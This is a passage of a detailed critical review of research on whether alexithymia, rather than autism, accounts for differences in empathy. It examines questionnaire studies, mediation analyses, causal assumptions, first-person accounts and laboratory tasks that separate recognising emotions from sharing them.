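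The researchers chose the general population because they doubt that results from groups matched on alexithymia, which are bound to be unusual, apply to autistic or non-autistic people at large. This is a fair concern about generalising, but it matters less for testing the alexithymia hypothesis, which is about autistic and non-autistic people with equal levels of alexithymia. The online sample did include many people with high alexithymia. The average TAS-20 score was 47.5 (SD 14), so if the scores were roughly normally distributed, about 50 of the 306 participants reached the usual cut-off of 61.

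These are the correlations in the first sample:

| | Alexithymia | Cognitive empathy | Affective empathy | Overall empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic traits | .46 | −.50 | −.26 | −.46 |
| Alexithymia | | −.44 | −.19 | −.39 |
| Cognitive empathy | | | .51 | .92 |

Both traits are associated with lower empathy and with each other, so it isn't obvious how much of the variation in empathy to attribute to each. Shah and colleagues addressed this with dominance analysis. In this method, the researcher adds a predictor to every possible combination of the other predictors, notes how much more of the variation in empathy the model explains each time, and averages these gains to get the predictor's general dominance weight.

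Autistic traits alone explain 21.2% (.46²) of the variation in overall empathy, and alexithymia alone explains 15.2%. The two predictors together explain 25.2%, so autistic traits add 10.0 points to what alexithymia explains, while alexithymia adds only 4.0 points to what autistic traits explain. Averaging what each predictor explains alone with what it adds to the other gives 15.6 points for autistic traits and 9.6 for alexithymia. Shah and colleagues also included sex, which accounts for some of the variation, and got weights of 0.147 for autistic traits and 0.084 for alexithymia.

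They tested how stable this ranking was by drawing 1,000 new samples from their data, and autistic traits ranked higher in 90.5% of them. They repeated the study with a second sample (354 people, judging by the reported statistics). The weights were closer, at 0.10 and 0.07, and autistic traits ranked higher in 75.9% of the resamples. Poor measurement of alexithymia probably does not explain the ranking, because answers to the TAS-20 were more consistent with one another (0.90 on a scale up to 1) than answers to the autism questionnaire (0.82).

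So autistic traits probably predict overall empathy scores better than alexithymia does, though not by much. Of the 31 statements, 19 concern cognitive empathy and 12 affective empathy, and the overall score correlates at .92 with its cognitive part. Bird and Cook already attribute difficulties with theory of mind to autism, so they would expect autistic traits to predict low scores on many of those 19 statements. A similar result for affective empathy would count more strongly against the hypothesis.

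### A coefficient that changes sign

People with more alexithymia reported slightly less affective empathy, with a correlation of −.19. But in Shah and colleagues' regression, which compares people with equal cognitive empathy, those with more alexithymia reported *more* affective empathy, with a standardised weight of +.13. The correlations in the table are enough to explain this change of sign.

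Take people who are one standard deviation above average in alexithymia. Alexithymia correlates at −.44 with cognitive empathy, so their cognitive empathy should be about .44 standard deviations below average. Cognitive and affective empathy correlate at .51, so on that ground alone their affective empathy should be .51 × .44 = .22 below average. It is actually only .19 below. They report a little more affective empathy than one would predict from their cognitive empathy. The standardised weight of alexithymia, with cognitive empathy held constant, is therefore

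(−.19 + .51 × .44) / (1 − .44²) = .034 / .806 ≈ +.04.

Adding autistic traits to this calculation raises the weight only to about +.05. Most of the remaining rise to +.13 must come from adding sex, the last variable in the model. Men in the sample reported more alexithymia and less affective empathy than women, so part of the original −.19 came from these differences between men and women.

The positive weight means that among people of the same sex, with the same levels of autistic traits and cognitive empathy, those with more alexithymia tended to report somewhat more affective empathy. Overall, people with alexithymia report less affective empathy than other people do. The positive weight also does not mean that alexithymia increases affect sharing. If alexithymia lowers cognitive empathy, then people with high alexithymia and average cognitive empathy are unusual, and something must be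 keeping their cognitive scores up. For example, they might take a great interest in other people, which could raise their affective scores as well.

The weight of alexithymia wasn't stable either. In the second sample it fell to +.07, which was not statistically significant, and autistic traits had a barely significant positive weight of +.12 instead. A difference between the sexes did recur. Among men the weight of alexithymia was +.24 in the first sample and +.20 in the second, while among women it was close to zero in both. Shah and colleagues had not predicted this difference, but its appearance in both samples makes it hard to dismiss. In the 2010 scanner study, the men with more alexithymia showed a *weaker* response, but that was a plain correlation that didn't hold cognitive empathy constant, so the two results don't directly conflict.

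Shah and colleagues also claim that autistic traits are the better predictor of higher affective empathy because their dominance weight was again larger (0.025 against 0.014), but dominance weights are calculated from squared numbers and can't show whether a relation is positive or negative. In the first sample, autistic traits on their own explain about 7% of the variation in affective empathy, and people with more of these traits score lower on it. Once cognitive empathy is in the model, autistic traits explain practically nothing, so nearly all of their weight in that sample comes from the negative relation. Both weights are also tiny next to 0.212 for cognitive empathy and 0.148 for sex. The researchers' more cautious conclusion that neither trait is a robust predictor of affective empathy seems right to draw from their data.

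That still counts against the alexithymia hypothesis. If alexithymia substantially reduces how much people share others' feelings, we would expect a correlation stronger than −.19 in a sample this large, unless the questionnaire measures sharing poorly.

### How much of the link runs through alexithymia

A mediation analysis checks more directly whether alexithymia explains the link between autism and empathy. It divides the link into an indirect part, which runs through alexithymia, and the remaining direct part. Under a strict version of the hypothesis, the direct part should be about zero.

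Mul and colleagues (2018) tried this with 26 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults. Autistic participants with alexithymia had lower cognitive and affective empathy than autistic participants without it. But in the mediation analysis, as Shah and colleagues summarise it, alexithymia accounted for only part of the link between autism and each kind of empathy. Shah and colleagues count this against the claim that alexithymia explains everything, but it is weak evidence, because few non-autistic participants had much alexithymia and a sample of 52 is too small to estimate the remaining effect precisely. Questionnaires also measure alexithymia imperfectly, so adjusting for the score doesn't fully adjust for the trait, and some of alexithymia's effect will look like a direct effect of autism. Shah and colleagues' own regressions have the same measurement problem.

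Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress*, analysed questionnaires from a much larger sample of 713 students at four Chinese universities. They used the personal distress and empathic concern subscales of the Interpersonal Reactivity Index instead of a single affective score, and they entered the three facets of alexithymia separately. Each indirect path from autistic traits through a facet of alexithymia is the product of two weights. For example, difficulty identifying feelings rose with autistic traits (.36), and personal distress rose with difficulty identifying feelings (.28), so that path is .36 × .28 = .10.

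| Path from autistic traits | To personal distress | To empathic concern |
|---|---|---|
| Through difficulty identifying feelings | +.10 | +.04 |
| Through difficulty describing feelings | +.01 | −.03 |
| Through externally oriented thinking | .00 | −.02 |
| Direct | +.17 | −.10 |
| Total | +.28 | −.11 |

Only two of the six indirect paths were statistically distinguishable from zero. The path through difficulty identifying feelings to distress accounts for over a third of the link between autistic traits and distress. The path through externally oriented thinking to concern is very small. The three paths to concern nearly cancel out, so alexithymia as a whole accounts for about −.01 of the total −.11 link between autistic traits and concern.

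Wang and colleagues take their results as support for the alexithymia hypothesis, while noting that the direct effects need some further explanation. That reading is rather generous, because the direct effect was larger than the indirect effect through alexithymia for both outcomes, and it made up almost all of the link with concern. The only notable indirect effect was towards more distress at other people's suffering, whereas the hypothesis concerns a reduced response.

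The Self to Other Model of Empathy, which Bird and Essi Viding proposed in 2014, could still explain the distress result. In this model, a person who catches another's feeling must also attribute it to the other person. Wang and colleagues suggest that people who have trouble identifying their feelings fail to do this, and so experience a friend's fear as a vague upset of their own. They would be affected by the fear and might be overwhelmed by it. This resembles the second type of alexithymia, in which arousal is normal but the person has poor access to it, more than it resembles an absence of shared feeling. Anxiety is a simpler explanation, since anxious people might report both confusion about their feelings and distress in tense situations. All the students said they had no history of mental illness, but many people without such a history are anxious.

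The split between distress and concern also helps explain why single affective scores give confusing results. In this sample, alexithymia correlated at +.34 with distress and −.10 with concern. If Wang and colleagues had added the two subscales together, as some researchers do, the total would have correlated at about +.14 with alexithymia and +.08 with autistic traits. Students with more alexithymia would have looked slightly more empathic, when they were more upset by others' suffering and cared slightly less about the sufferer.

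The results for autistic traits call for some caution because answers to the Chinese version of the Autism-Spectrum Quotient were only modestly consistent with each other (0.65), which tends to weaken every correlation that involves it. The attention to detail subscale also showed a different pattern from the others. Students who scored high on it were less externally oriented in their thinking and, through this, reported slightly more concern. A total score for autistic traits therefore combines traits that may be related to empathy in opposite ways.

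### If autism contributes to alexithymia

A mediation analysis assumes the direction of cause and effect. None of these studies manipulated anything or followed people over time, so their data can't establish that direction. The choice of direction matters a good deal, as Shah and colleagues' figures for overall empathy show (again leaving out sex). With both traits in the model, autistic traits have a weight of −.36 and alexithymia has a weight of −.23.

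Suppose first that being autistic makes a person more likely to develop alexithymia. Then the full −.46 is the effect of autism, of which −.36 is direct and about −.10 (.46 × −.23) comes through alexithymia. A researcher who controls for alexithymia removes that indirect part and so underestimates the effect of autism.

Suppose that autism and alexithymia have a common cause, perhaps a shared genetic vulnerability, and that neither affects the other. In that case, the −.10 is not an effect of autism, so it is right to control for alexithymia, and −.36 is the better estimate.

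Alexithymia could even contribute to autistic traits. Someone who can't say what they feel might start avoiding personal conversation, and then agree with more of the autism questionnaire's statements about preferring to be alone. If so, alexithymia has a total effect of −.39, of which −.16 is mediated by autistic traits.

All three stories fit the correlations equally well, so a larger sample of the same kind could not show which is right. Other evidence can help. Autism appears early in childhood, before children can say much about their feelings, which makes it hard to believe that alexithymia causes diagnosed autism, though it might still raise scores on a questionnaire of autistic traits. Deciding between the first two stories is harder. Livingston and Livingston (2016), in *Alexithymia, not autism, is associated with impaired interoception*, discuss a possible link through poor interoception,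 the sensing of the body's internal state, which researchers have connected with both conditions. If autism disturbs interoception and this leads to alexithymia, the first story is right. But the study they comment on, by Shah, Bird and others, concluded that poor interoception is associated with alexithymia and not with autism, which would fit the second story better.

Shah and colleagues call for longitudinal research. Following children from an early age would at least show which difficulties come first, although a common cause could also produce a regular order. Reducing alexithymia and then measuring empathy would be a stronger test. *Alexithymia and Autistic Traits as Contributing Factors to Empathy Difficulties* suggests that mindfulness training might help autistic children become more aware of their own emotions and so of other people's. If such training reduced alexithymia in a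 randomised trial and empathy then rose, that would be good evidence that alexithymia affects empathy, provided the training didn't also improve empathy in some other way. It still wouldn't show what caused the alexithymia.

### Parents and children disagree

That study of preadolescents, by researchers in Edinburgh, gives the hypothesis qualified support. Alexithymia predicted a combined empathy score better than autistic traits did, but the sample was 59 children aged 8 to 12, of whom five were autistic according to their parents. The researchers measured empathy with a questionnaire for the child, another for a parent, and a task in which children looked at pictures of social situations where some of the faces were blank and said how the person would feel and why. Both the child and the parent reported on the child's alexithymia, but only the parent reported on autistic traits.

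In the combined analysis, alexithymia had a weight of −.42 and autistic traits −.33, and only alexithymia remained significant after correction for multiple tests. But the combined alexithymia score is the average of two reports that had almost nothing to do with each other. The correlation between what parents and children said about the child's alexithymia was .05. It is doubtful that both measured the same trait. The separate correlations with empathy look like this:

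| | Empathy, parent's report | Empathy, child's report | Picture task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic traits, parent's report | −.77 | −.16 | −.26 |
| Alexithymia, parent's report | −.71 | −.30 | −.23 |
| Alexithymia, child's report | −.18 | −.34 | −.24 |

The same parent answered both questionnaires in the two cases where the correlation was very high. When the answers came from different people, or from a task, no correlation was stronger than −.30. A parent who thinks of a child as distant will probably say so on any questionnaire, whatever it is meant to measure.

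The ranking of the two traits also depends on the measure. On parent-reported empathy, autistic traits had the larger weight (−.54 against −.36 for parent-reported alexithymia). On children's own reports, alexithymia was the stronger predictor, but no longer significantly so after correction. On the picture task, autistic traits predicted lower scores until alexithymia was added to the model, but alexithymia's own weight wasn't significant either (−.14 against −.16). The two traits overlapped too much for the researchers to separate them in such a small sample. I think the study gives the hypothesis at most mild support in children.

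### What the statements measure

An empathy questionnaire records how someone describes a person and may miss what that person feels. The parents' reports are an extreme case of this problem. Fletcher-Watson and Bird direct most of their criticism at the Empathy Quotient, a self-report scale of 60 items (40 in its short form) that provides much of the evidence for an autistic empathy deficit. Its statements cover all four steps of an empathic episode. One statement, about quickly spotting that someone in a group feels awkward, concerns noticing. Another, about being told that one understands how others feel, concerns interpreting. "Seeing people cry doesn't really upset me" concerns the feeling itself. Respondents also lose points if they would tell a friend truthfully that they dislike the friend's haircut, although this has more to do with manners than with empathy.

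Statistical analyses have found three groups of items in the scale, for cognitive empathy, emotional reactivity and social skills, but researchers still mostly report only the total. Someone who fully shares other people's feelings could therefore get a low total for other reasons, such as being blunt when asked about a haircut. Shah and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a questionnaire with separate cognitive and affective scores.

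Any questionnaire about sharing emotions relies on people with alexithymia to report feelings they have trouble identifying. To agree that a friend's sadness makes them sad, they must notice their own sadness and recognise it as sadness. Those who share the sadness without recognising it will probably disagree, which would make alexithymia seem to reduce sharing more than it does. If this were the only bias, the weak correlation of −.19 would overstate the true relationship, which would count further against the hypothesis. But people who are unsure what they feel may also answer haphazardly, or according to what they think a good friend should feel, and both would hide a real reduction in sharing. The size of the correlation isn't enough to tell which of these biases affected the answers.

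Fletcher-Watson and Bird also object that autistic people's answers may reflect what professionals have told them for decades, that autism involves a lack of empathy. An autistic volunteer who reports normal empathy contradicts those professionals and may even seem to deny the diagnosis, so some may report a deficit they don't have. Several questionnaire statements are also about what other people say about the respondent, and non-autistic people often misjudge autistic people's emotions. These problems could well inflate the difference between diagnosed and undiagnosed groups, but they have little bearing on Shah and colleagues' samples, which came from the general population.

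Questionnaires for autistic traits also have weaknesses. According to Wang and colleagues, the full Autism-Spectrum Quotient has subscales for social skills, communication and imagination. A question about whether someone finds social situations easy is similar to one about whether they understand people, so some of the correlation between autistic traits and cognitive empathy may come from asking nearly the same thing twice. Fletcher-Watson and Bird describe an experiment by Gernsbacher and colleagues, who reworded the questionnaire to emphasise that the respondent belonged to an out-group. Both autistic and non-autistic people then scored higher on autistic traits, so the score evidently depends partly on whom respondents have in mind when they think of other people.

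Comparing groups also requires that the same score mean the same thing in each. Shah and colleagues cite research suggesting that the autism questionnaire measures the same trait in people with and without a diagnosis. This was less clear for empathy questionnaires. Brett, Preece and colleagues (2024) suspected that measurement problems had influenced earlier findings. To examine this, in *Empathy and Autism*, they gave the Perth Empathy Scale to 239 autistic and 690 non-autistic people.

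### Autistic people's own accounts

In *Autistic People's Experience of Empathy and the Autistic Empathy Deficit Narrative*, Kimber, Verrier and Connolly (2023) asked 76 autistic adults open questions about empathy in an online survey and sorted the answers into themes. The answers varied widely. Some respondents said they lacked empathy, while many others described empathy so strong that it overwhelmed or distressed them, which the researchers call hyper-empathy. One respondent quoted in Sheffield Hallam University's press release about the study, *Autistic people more likely to feel overwhelming 'hyper-empathy'*, says, "I feel empathy so much that it's painful."

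The release's headline goes further than the survey can support. Kimber and colleagues asked only autistic people, so they couldn't tell whether autistic people are more likely than others to feel this way. They also recruited from active online autism communities, whose members may not be typical, and they couldn't ask anyone to clarify an answer.

Fletcher-Watson and Bird quote Hari Srinivasan, an autistic writer, who describes taking in the emotions of everyone he talks to, whether or not they voice them, as "an emotional roller-coaster ride". He adds that his face and body may not show it in the way people expect. In posts collected for *Autistic discussion forums*, three people said they had too much empathy, and five said their trouble was entirely or mainly with expressing empathy rather than feeling it. The last group closely fits the four-step account, with a normal feeling step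 and an unconventional response.

Chapple, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Empathic Deficit Models of Autism Through Responses to Serious Literature*, used fiction to draw out richer responses than quick judgments about strangers' faces allow. Eight autistic and seven non-autistic people read *Of Mice and Men* over six days. In a related study of reading aloud, *Exploring the different cognitive, emotional and imaginative experiences*, autistic readers were more likely than non-autistic ones to share the emotions in a text. Readers have time, and an author often supplies cues that a person might miss in conversation, so this is some evidence that people can share an emotion once it is easier to notice and interpret. However, the evidence relies on the researchers' interpretation of what readers said, and a reader could be moved by a memory of their own that the text brought up.

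If at least some of these accounts are accurate, they refute the claim that all autistic people lack empathy. They only partly fit the alexithymia hypothesis, which predicts that empathy will vary among autistic people but gives no reason to expect it to be unusually strong.

Some of what respondents call hyper-empathy could be personal distress, which means being overwhelmed by another person's pain or feeling unwell because of it. Singer's account would predict such distress when the distinction between self and other blurs, and Wang and colleagues found that students with more autistic traits reported more distress and slightly less concern. The experience would still be real, and still a reaction to someone else's suffering. It might also lead the person to withdraw, which an observer could easily mistake for indifference. A survey that collected TAS-20 scores along with first-person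 accounts could test whether the most overwhelmed respondents also have trouble identifying what they feel.

The objection that people repeat what others have told them about themselves also applies here, in the opposite direction. Someone who spends time in communities where hyper-empathy is a familiar idea may come to describe an ordinary reaction as hyper-empathy. Still, the accounts include details that a rating scale would miss. Some of Kimber and colleagues' respondents said that empathising takes deliberate effort, because they have to search for cues that others pick up without trying. Some found it easier with people close to them, with other autistic people or with animals. If that is generally true, experiments that show autistic people pictures of strangers test them under conditions they find harder. The men in the 2010 scanner study, by contrast, were responding to the pain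 of someone they knew.

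## Laboratory tasks that separate recognising an emotion from sharing it

On questionnaires, people report how they usually respond to others. In a laboratory task, they see or read about one person and say what that person feels, what they feel themselves, or both. With both answers, researchers can distinguish a participant who misread the person from one who read the person correctly but was hardly affected. Many tasks collect only one of the answers, and even when a task collects both, researchers often score them in a way that mixes recognition with sharing.

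### Sharing what one thinks another person feels

Empathy is usually defined as sharing another person's state, which requires identifying the state and then coming to share it. Coll, Viding and colleagues (2017) argued in *Are we really measuring empathy?* that it is therefore not very informative to say that a person or group lacks empathy, because either step could have failed. They proposed measuring the two steps separately. They defined affect sharing as the degree to which identifying another person's state causes a corresponding state in the observer. Under this definition, researchers should compare the observer's feeling with what the observer *thinks* the other person feels, even if the observer is wrong.

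Suppose a woman talks about losing her job and rates her own feelings at −6, on a scale from −10 (very unpleasant) to +10 (very pleasant). Four people watch her:

| Observer | Judges her at | Feels | Recognition error | Sharing gap | Simple mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | −2 | −2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Ben | −6 | −1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Clara | −10 | −6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| David | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

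The recognition error is the distance between the woman's rating and the observer's judgment of her. The sharing gap is the distance between that judgment and the observer's own feeling. The simple mismatch is the distance between the woman's feeling and the observer's, and it corresponds to the usual definition of empathy.

Anna thinks that the woman is only slightly upset and feels slightly upset with her. Ben knows exactly how bad she feels and is barely affected. Their simple mismatch scores are 4 and 5, so they look about equally unempathic, although practice in reading people might help Anna and would do nothing for Ben. With signed numbers, the relation is

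(target − felt) = (target − judged) + (judged − felt),

so the simple score adds the two errors together. The errors can also cancel. Clara greatly overestimates the woman's distress and feels much less than she thinks the woman feels, yet her simple score is perfect.

Santiesteban and Bird (2020) admit in *Individuals with Autism Share Others' Emotions* that the proposal departs radically from the everyday meaning of empathy. Under it, someone who mistakes sobbing for laughter and cheers up would count as sharing emotions normally. But this is the right criterion for testing the alexithymia hypothesis, which concerns whether believing that someone else is upset makes a person upset.

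A single clip can't show whether David shares feelings. He thinks the woman is calm and stays calm himself, so he has no sharing gap, but he saw no distress to share. Researchers would need to show him many clips and measure how much his own feeling changes for each point of distress he sees in others. If his feelings fell from 0 to −4 as his judgments fell from 0 to −8, he would be sharing about half of the distress he saw.

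Matching ratings also don't show that one feeling caused the other. Someone in a low mood may assume that everyone else is low too, so the two ratings agree without any sharing of emotion. The rating of one's own feeling is still a self-report, which is difficult for people with alexithymia.

### Alexithymia and the reading of faces

Cook, Brewer and colleagues (2013) provided much of the evidence that alexithymia, rather than autism, predicts poor recognition of facial expressions. *Relationships between Affect Recognition, Empathy, Alexithymia, and Co-Occurring Conditions in Autism* summarises their work, in which autistic and non-autistic groups recognised expressions equally well once the researchers controlled for alexithymia. In a regression, alexithymia predicted accuracy and an autism diagnosis did not. People with more alexithymia could still tell whether two images of expressions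 were identical, and had difficulty only in interpreting the expressions.

People who do badly on a recognition test might know what emotion they are seeing but lack the word for it. Most of these tests ask people to choose a label, and a review by Sivathasan and colleagues suggests that verbal IQ influences emotion recognition more than alexithymia does. This is a particular problem for the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, which asks people to choose one of four words for each of 36 photographs of eyes.

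Researchers disagree about what the Eyes Test measures. *Heartfelt empathy?* (2015) used it to assess affect sharing, on the theory that people recognise an expression by simulating it. *Sex and age differences in "theory of mind" across 57 countries* (2022), with data from 312,739 people, treated it as a theory-of-mind test. *The link between basic visual processing and higher-level social cognition* (2026) used it to measure emotion recognition and measured theory of mind with 18 videos of social interactions. Participants in the 2026 study could see a word's definition by moving the cursor over it, which should reduce the effect of vocabulary.

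The 2026 choice agrees with the conclusion that Oakley, Brewer and colleagues (2016) reached in *Theory of Mind Is Not Theory of Emotion* by comparing the Eyes Test with the Movie for the Assessment of Social Cognition. They tested 19 autistic and 23 non-autistic adults with similar IQs and fairly similar levels of alexithymia (TAS-20 averages of 57.6 and 52.4). The movie is a 15-minute film about four people socialising. It stops at intervals for a total of 45 questions about why the characters behave as they do, such as "What is Sandra thinking?"

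| | Eyes Test (of 36) | Film (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic | 26.3 | 31.2 |
| Non-autistic | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| With alexithymia | 24.7 | 34.7 |
| Without alexithymia | 27.4 | 33.2 |

Autism was associated with lower scores on the film test, and alexithymia with lower scores on the Eyes Test. The other two comparisons showed no significant difference. If both tests measured theory of mind, the autistic group should have done worse on both. Oakley and colleagues concluded that the Eyes Test measures emotion recognition, and that researchers may have to reconsider conclusions from more than 2,000 studies that cite it.

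The alexithymia hypothesis predicts this pattern, but only 14 participants had alexithymia. Oakley and colleagues planned their sample to detect a group difference of 1.27 standard deviations on the Eyes Test, as large as the one in the original research. The 95% interval for the difference they found runs from autistic people scoring 0.5 standard deviations better to scoring 0.7 worse, so autism could still have a moderate effect on test performance.

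The regressions showed a less clear pattern than the group averages. Alexithymia predicted Eyes Test scores after adjustment for gender and autistic traits. But autistic traits didn't significantly predict the film score until the researchers dropped the 18 questions that depend more on emotion, and even then the result was barely significant (p = 0.046). The models also didn't include verbal ability. Oakley and colleagues had matched the autistic and non-autistic groups on IQ, but that doesn't ensure that people with and without alexithymia knew the Eyes Test's words equally well.

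The film's 18 emotion questions also pose a problem for the hypothesis. If people with alexithymia can't recognise what others feel, they should lose points on these questions, yet they scored slightly higher than the others on the film as a whole. Perhaps the plot and dialogue gave them enough information to work out what a character felt. If so, alexithymia makes it harder to name an emotion from the eyes alone, but not necessarily to understand someone's feelings when the situation is clear.

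Results from other experiments conflict on whether autism matters for recognition. Keating and colleagues found that autistic traits, not alexithymia, predicted how accurately people recognised angry faces. *Relationships between Affect Recognition* reports a study of about 110 children aged 8 to 17, roughly half of them autistic, in which both alexithymia and an autism diagnosis were associated with poorer recognition. The children matched photographs of faces that showed similar feelings, in one part from memory, so the test required less vocabulary than the Eyes Test. The paper attributes the autistic children's lower perspective-taking and higher personal distress, both measured by questionnaire, mainly to alexithymia. The strict claim about recognition therefore fails in two samples of young people, this one and the adolescent sample in which alexithymia didn't explain the link between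 autistic traits and recognition.

### Tasks that measure both

Dziobek and colleagues (2008) developed the Multifaceted Empathy Test to measure both recognition of emotions and emotional responses to them. Participants look at pictures of people, say what each person feels, and report their own arousal and concern. Santiesteban and Bird count its results among the evidence that autistic people recognise emotions less well but respond to them normally. Using a task of this kind, Alkan Härtwig and colleagues found the reverse in non-autistic people with high alexithymia, who recognised emotions normally but responded to them less strongly.

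Together the two results suggest that autism affects recognition and alexithymia affects the response. This would fit what the alexithymia hypothesis says about sharing, but it contradicts what it says about recognition, since Cook and Oakley and their colleagues found that people with alexithymia read faces worse. The test also doesn't measure affect sharing as Coll and colleagues proposed it, because arousal and concern don't have to match what the other person feels.

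Santiesteban and Bird built their own task to follow the proposal more closely. Volunteers recorded clips of about 30 seconds, one about a real event that had made them very sad and one about something neutral, such as their journey to work. They then watched their clips and continuously rated how they had felt while speaking, from 0 (extremely calm) to 10 (extremely upset). In one block of trials, 21 autistic and 45 non-autistic adults rated their own feelings while a clip played and judged the speaker's feelings when it was over. In the other block, the order was reversed.

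All the comparisons adjusted for alexithymia. For ratings made during the clips, the groups didn't differ significantly in recognition, in affect sharing or in the simple mismatch between the participant's feeling and the speaker's. For ratings made afterwards, the autistic group did worse on sad clips in two of the three:

| Ratings after sad clips | Autistic | Non-autistic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
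| Recognition error | 2.69 | 1.11 | 1.58 |
| Simple mismatch | 4.58 | 2.60 | 1.98 |
| Sharing gap (by subtraction) | 1.89 | 1.49 | 0.40 |

The last row follows from the equation above and is only approximate, because participants rated themselves and the speaker in different blocks. About four fifths of the roughly 2-point difference between the groups comes from recognition. The autistic participants underestimated how upset the speakers had been, and what they felt was about as far below their own estimate as in the other group. A researcher who had recorded only what the speakers and the participants felt would have put the whole difference down to reduced empathy in autism.

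The paper's title claims more than its data support. To test whether the groups shared emotion equally, Santiesteban and Bird calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. By convention, a Bayes factor of at least three counts as substantial evidence. The affect-sharing ratings given during the clips were about 2.6 times more likely if the groups didn't differ than if they did, and the ratings given afterwards only 1.7 times, so the evidence for equal sharing is weak.

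The adjustment for alexithymia weakens the comparison further. The autistic group averaged 64.7 on the TAS-20 and the non-autistic group 43.3. Sixteen of the 21 autistic participants scored 61 or more, but probably almost no one in the non-autistic group did, judging by its mean and spread. The statistical model therefore had to estimate how non-autistic people with alexithymia would have responded from a sample that included almost none of them. Shah and colleagues object that matched samples are unusual, but unmatched samples have this problem instead. By a rough calculation, with groups of this size and so little overlap, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference in sharing of about 1.1 standard deviations or more.

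Santiesteban and Bird attribute the poorer recognition after the clips to theory of mind. Reflecting on a clip requires explicit reasoning about another mind, usually a non-autistic one in this case, whereas a rating during the clip is more immediate. Memory probably isn't the reason, since the two groups remembered stories equally well. But it isn't clear that recognition during the clips was normal, because the Bayes factor for that comparison was inconclusive. The explanation also makes the alexithymia hypothesis harder to test. If poor recognition is attributed to alexithymia when it disappears after adjustment, and to theory of mind when it doesn't, hardly any recognition result could contradict the hypothesis.

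The prediction is clearer for sharing, and it has modest support. Across all participants, those with more alexithymia had larger sharing gaps after the clips (r = 0.28). This correlation doesn't adjust for autism, and people who are unsure what they feel may simply give less precise ratings.

After each clip, participants also recorded a short message to the speaker. A researcher who had not been told which participants were autistic scored the messages, and found that autistic participants used fewer phrases such as "I'm sorry to hear that" and showed fewer signs of distress in their voices and faces. Adam Smith's *empathy imbalance hypothesis* (2009) predicts the opposite, that autistic people share so much emotion that it overwhelms them. The result also seems to conflict with the first-person accounts of hyper-empathy. But the scoring relied on conventional signs of sympathy, and Hari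 Srinivasan pointed out that his face may not show what he feels. These participants would have seemed much colder from their messages alone than their ratings suggest.

McKenzie, Russell and colleagues (2022) used a related task with 29 autistic and 31 non-autistic young adults. Participants tracked the intensity of a narrator's emotion while a clip played, then named the emotion and said what they had felt. The autistic group was less accurate only when tracking anger, and did as well as the non-autistic group at naming and sharing the emotions, although they had described themselves as less empathic on a questionnaire. In Santiesteban and Bird's sample, too, the autistic participants scored much lower on questionnaire measures of empathic concern and perspective-taking. The difference between questionnaire and task results fits Fletcher-Watson and Bird's objection to autistic people's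 self-reports, but it could also mean that a short clip with clear instructions is easier than ordinary life.

*The Influence of Affective Empathy and Autism Spectrum Traits on Empathic Accuracy* (2014) describes how Zaki and colleagues developed the tracking score, known as empathic accuracy, by correlating an observer's continuous ratings with the narrator's own. A correlation ignores the overall level of the ratings. If a narrator's distress rises from 4 to 8 and an observer rates it as rising from 1 to 2 at the same moments, the observer gets a perfect score but would be several points out on Santiesteban and Bird's measure. So people could do well on one task and badly on the other even if their understanding was consistent.

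In *Impairment of affective and cognitive empathy in high functioning autism* (2024), 34 autistic and 33 non-autistic people read short descriptions of emotional situations. They rated how they would feel in each situation, how a friend or a stranger would feel in it (cognitive empathy), and how they would feel imagining that person there (affective empathy). The autistic group scored lower on all of these. Their weaker expected reactions to being in the situations themselves statistically accounted for some or all of the group difference in both kinds of empathy.

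The researchers scored the answers against average ratings from a norm group, so this is less direct evidence against normal sharing in autism than it looks. Suppose most people would rate a piece of bad news at −6, and one participant would rate it at −3. She may assume that a friend would also rate it at −3, and feel −3 on the friend's behalf. She scores low against the norm on both recognition and affective empathy, although by Coll and colleagues' standard she shares everything she thinks her friend feels. The data needed to check this should exist, since participants rated both the other person and themselves.

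### Whose emotions the test shows

How accurately an observer reads emotions also depends on the person being read, although researchers attribute misreading to the observer in all these tasks. In the original work on empathic accuracy, observers who reported more affective empathy were more accurate, but only with narrators who described themselves as expressive.

Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, argued more broadly in 2012 that when autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, the failure is mutual, "a disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors". He called this the *double empathy problem*. In his view, non-autistic people are as bad at understanding autistic people as the reverse, but their failures don't lead to a diagnosis because they are the majority. If he is right, an autistic person's low score on a test made with non-autistic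 faces partly reflects unfamiliarity, as a low score on a test in a second language would.

There is decent evidence that non-autistic people misread autistic people. Sheppard and colleagues (2016) showed non-autistic observers short, silent videos of autistic and non-autistic people reacting to one of four things, such as a joke or a compliment. The observers had more trouble working out what the autistic people were reacting to, though they mostly rated both groups as equally expressive. Davis and Crompton (2021), in *What do new findings about social interaction in autistic adults mean*, add that non-autistic people overestimate how egocentric autistic people are, and judge those they find hard to read less favourably.

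The evidence that autistic people read *each other* well is weaker. Davis and Crompton point out that many report being more comfortable with other autistic people and better able to predict their behaviour, but experiments on recognition don't show the same advantage. *Do you feel me?* (Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with photographs in which autistic observers were as poor as non-autistic ones at recognising autistic people's expressions, so some of these expressions may be hard for anyone to read. In another experiment, by Edey and colleagues (2016), people moved triangles to show actions such as coaxing or mocking. Non-autistic viewers understood the animations better when a non-autistic person had made them, while autistic viewers did equally well with both kinds.

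Cheang and colleagues tested both recognition and sharing by showing 81 people from the general population ten clips of autistic and non-autistic narrators recalling emotional events, without saying who was autistic. Participants tracked autistic narrators' emotions less accurately for happiness (a correlation of 0.78, against 0.87 for non-autistic narrators) and sadness (0.86 against 0.91), with no significant difference for anger, fear or neutral events. Participants named the emotions of both groups equally well and were equally likely to feel the same emotion. For anger and fear, they reported slightly stronger bodily sensations with the autistic narrators, though the averages were below 1 on a scale from 0 to 10.

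These differences come from only two autistic and two non-autistic narrators. With so many observers, it is fairly certain that people found these particular autistic narrators harder to follow. But different narrators might have produced the opposite result, so the finding is weak evidence about autistic people in general.

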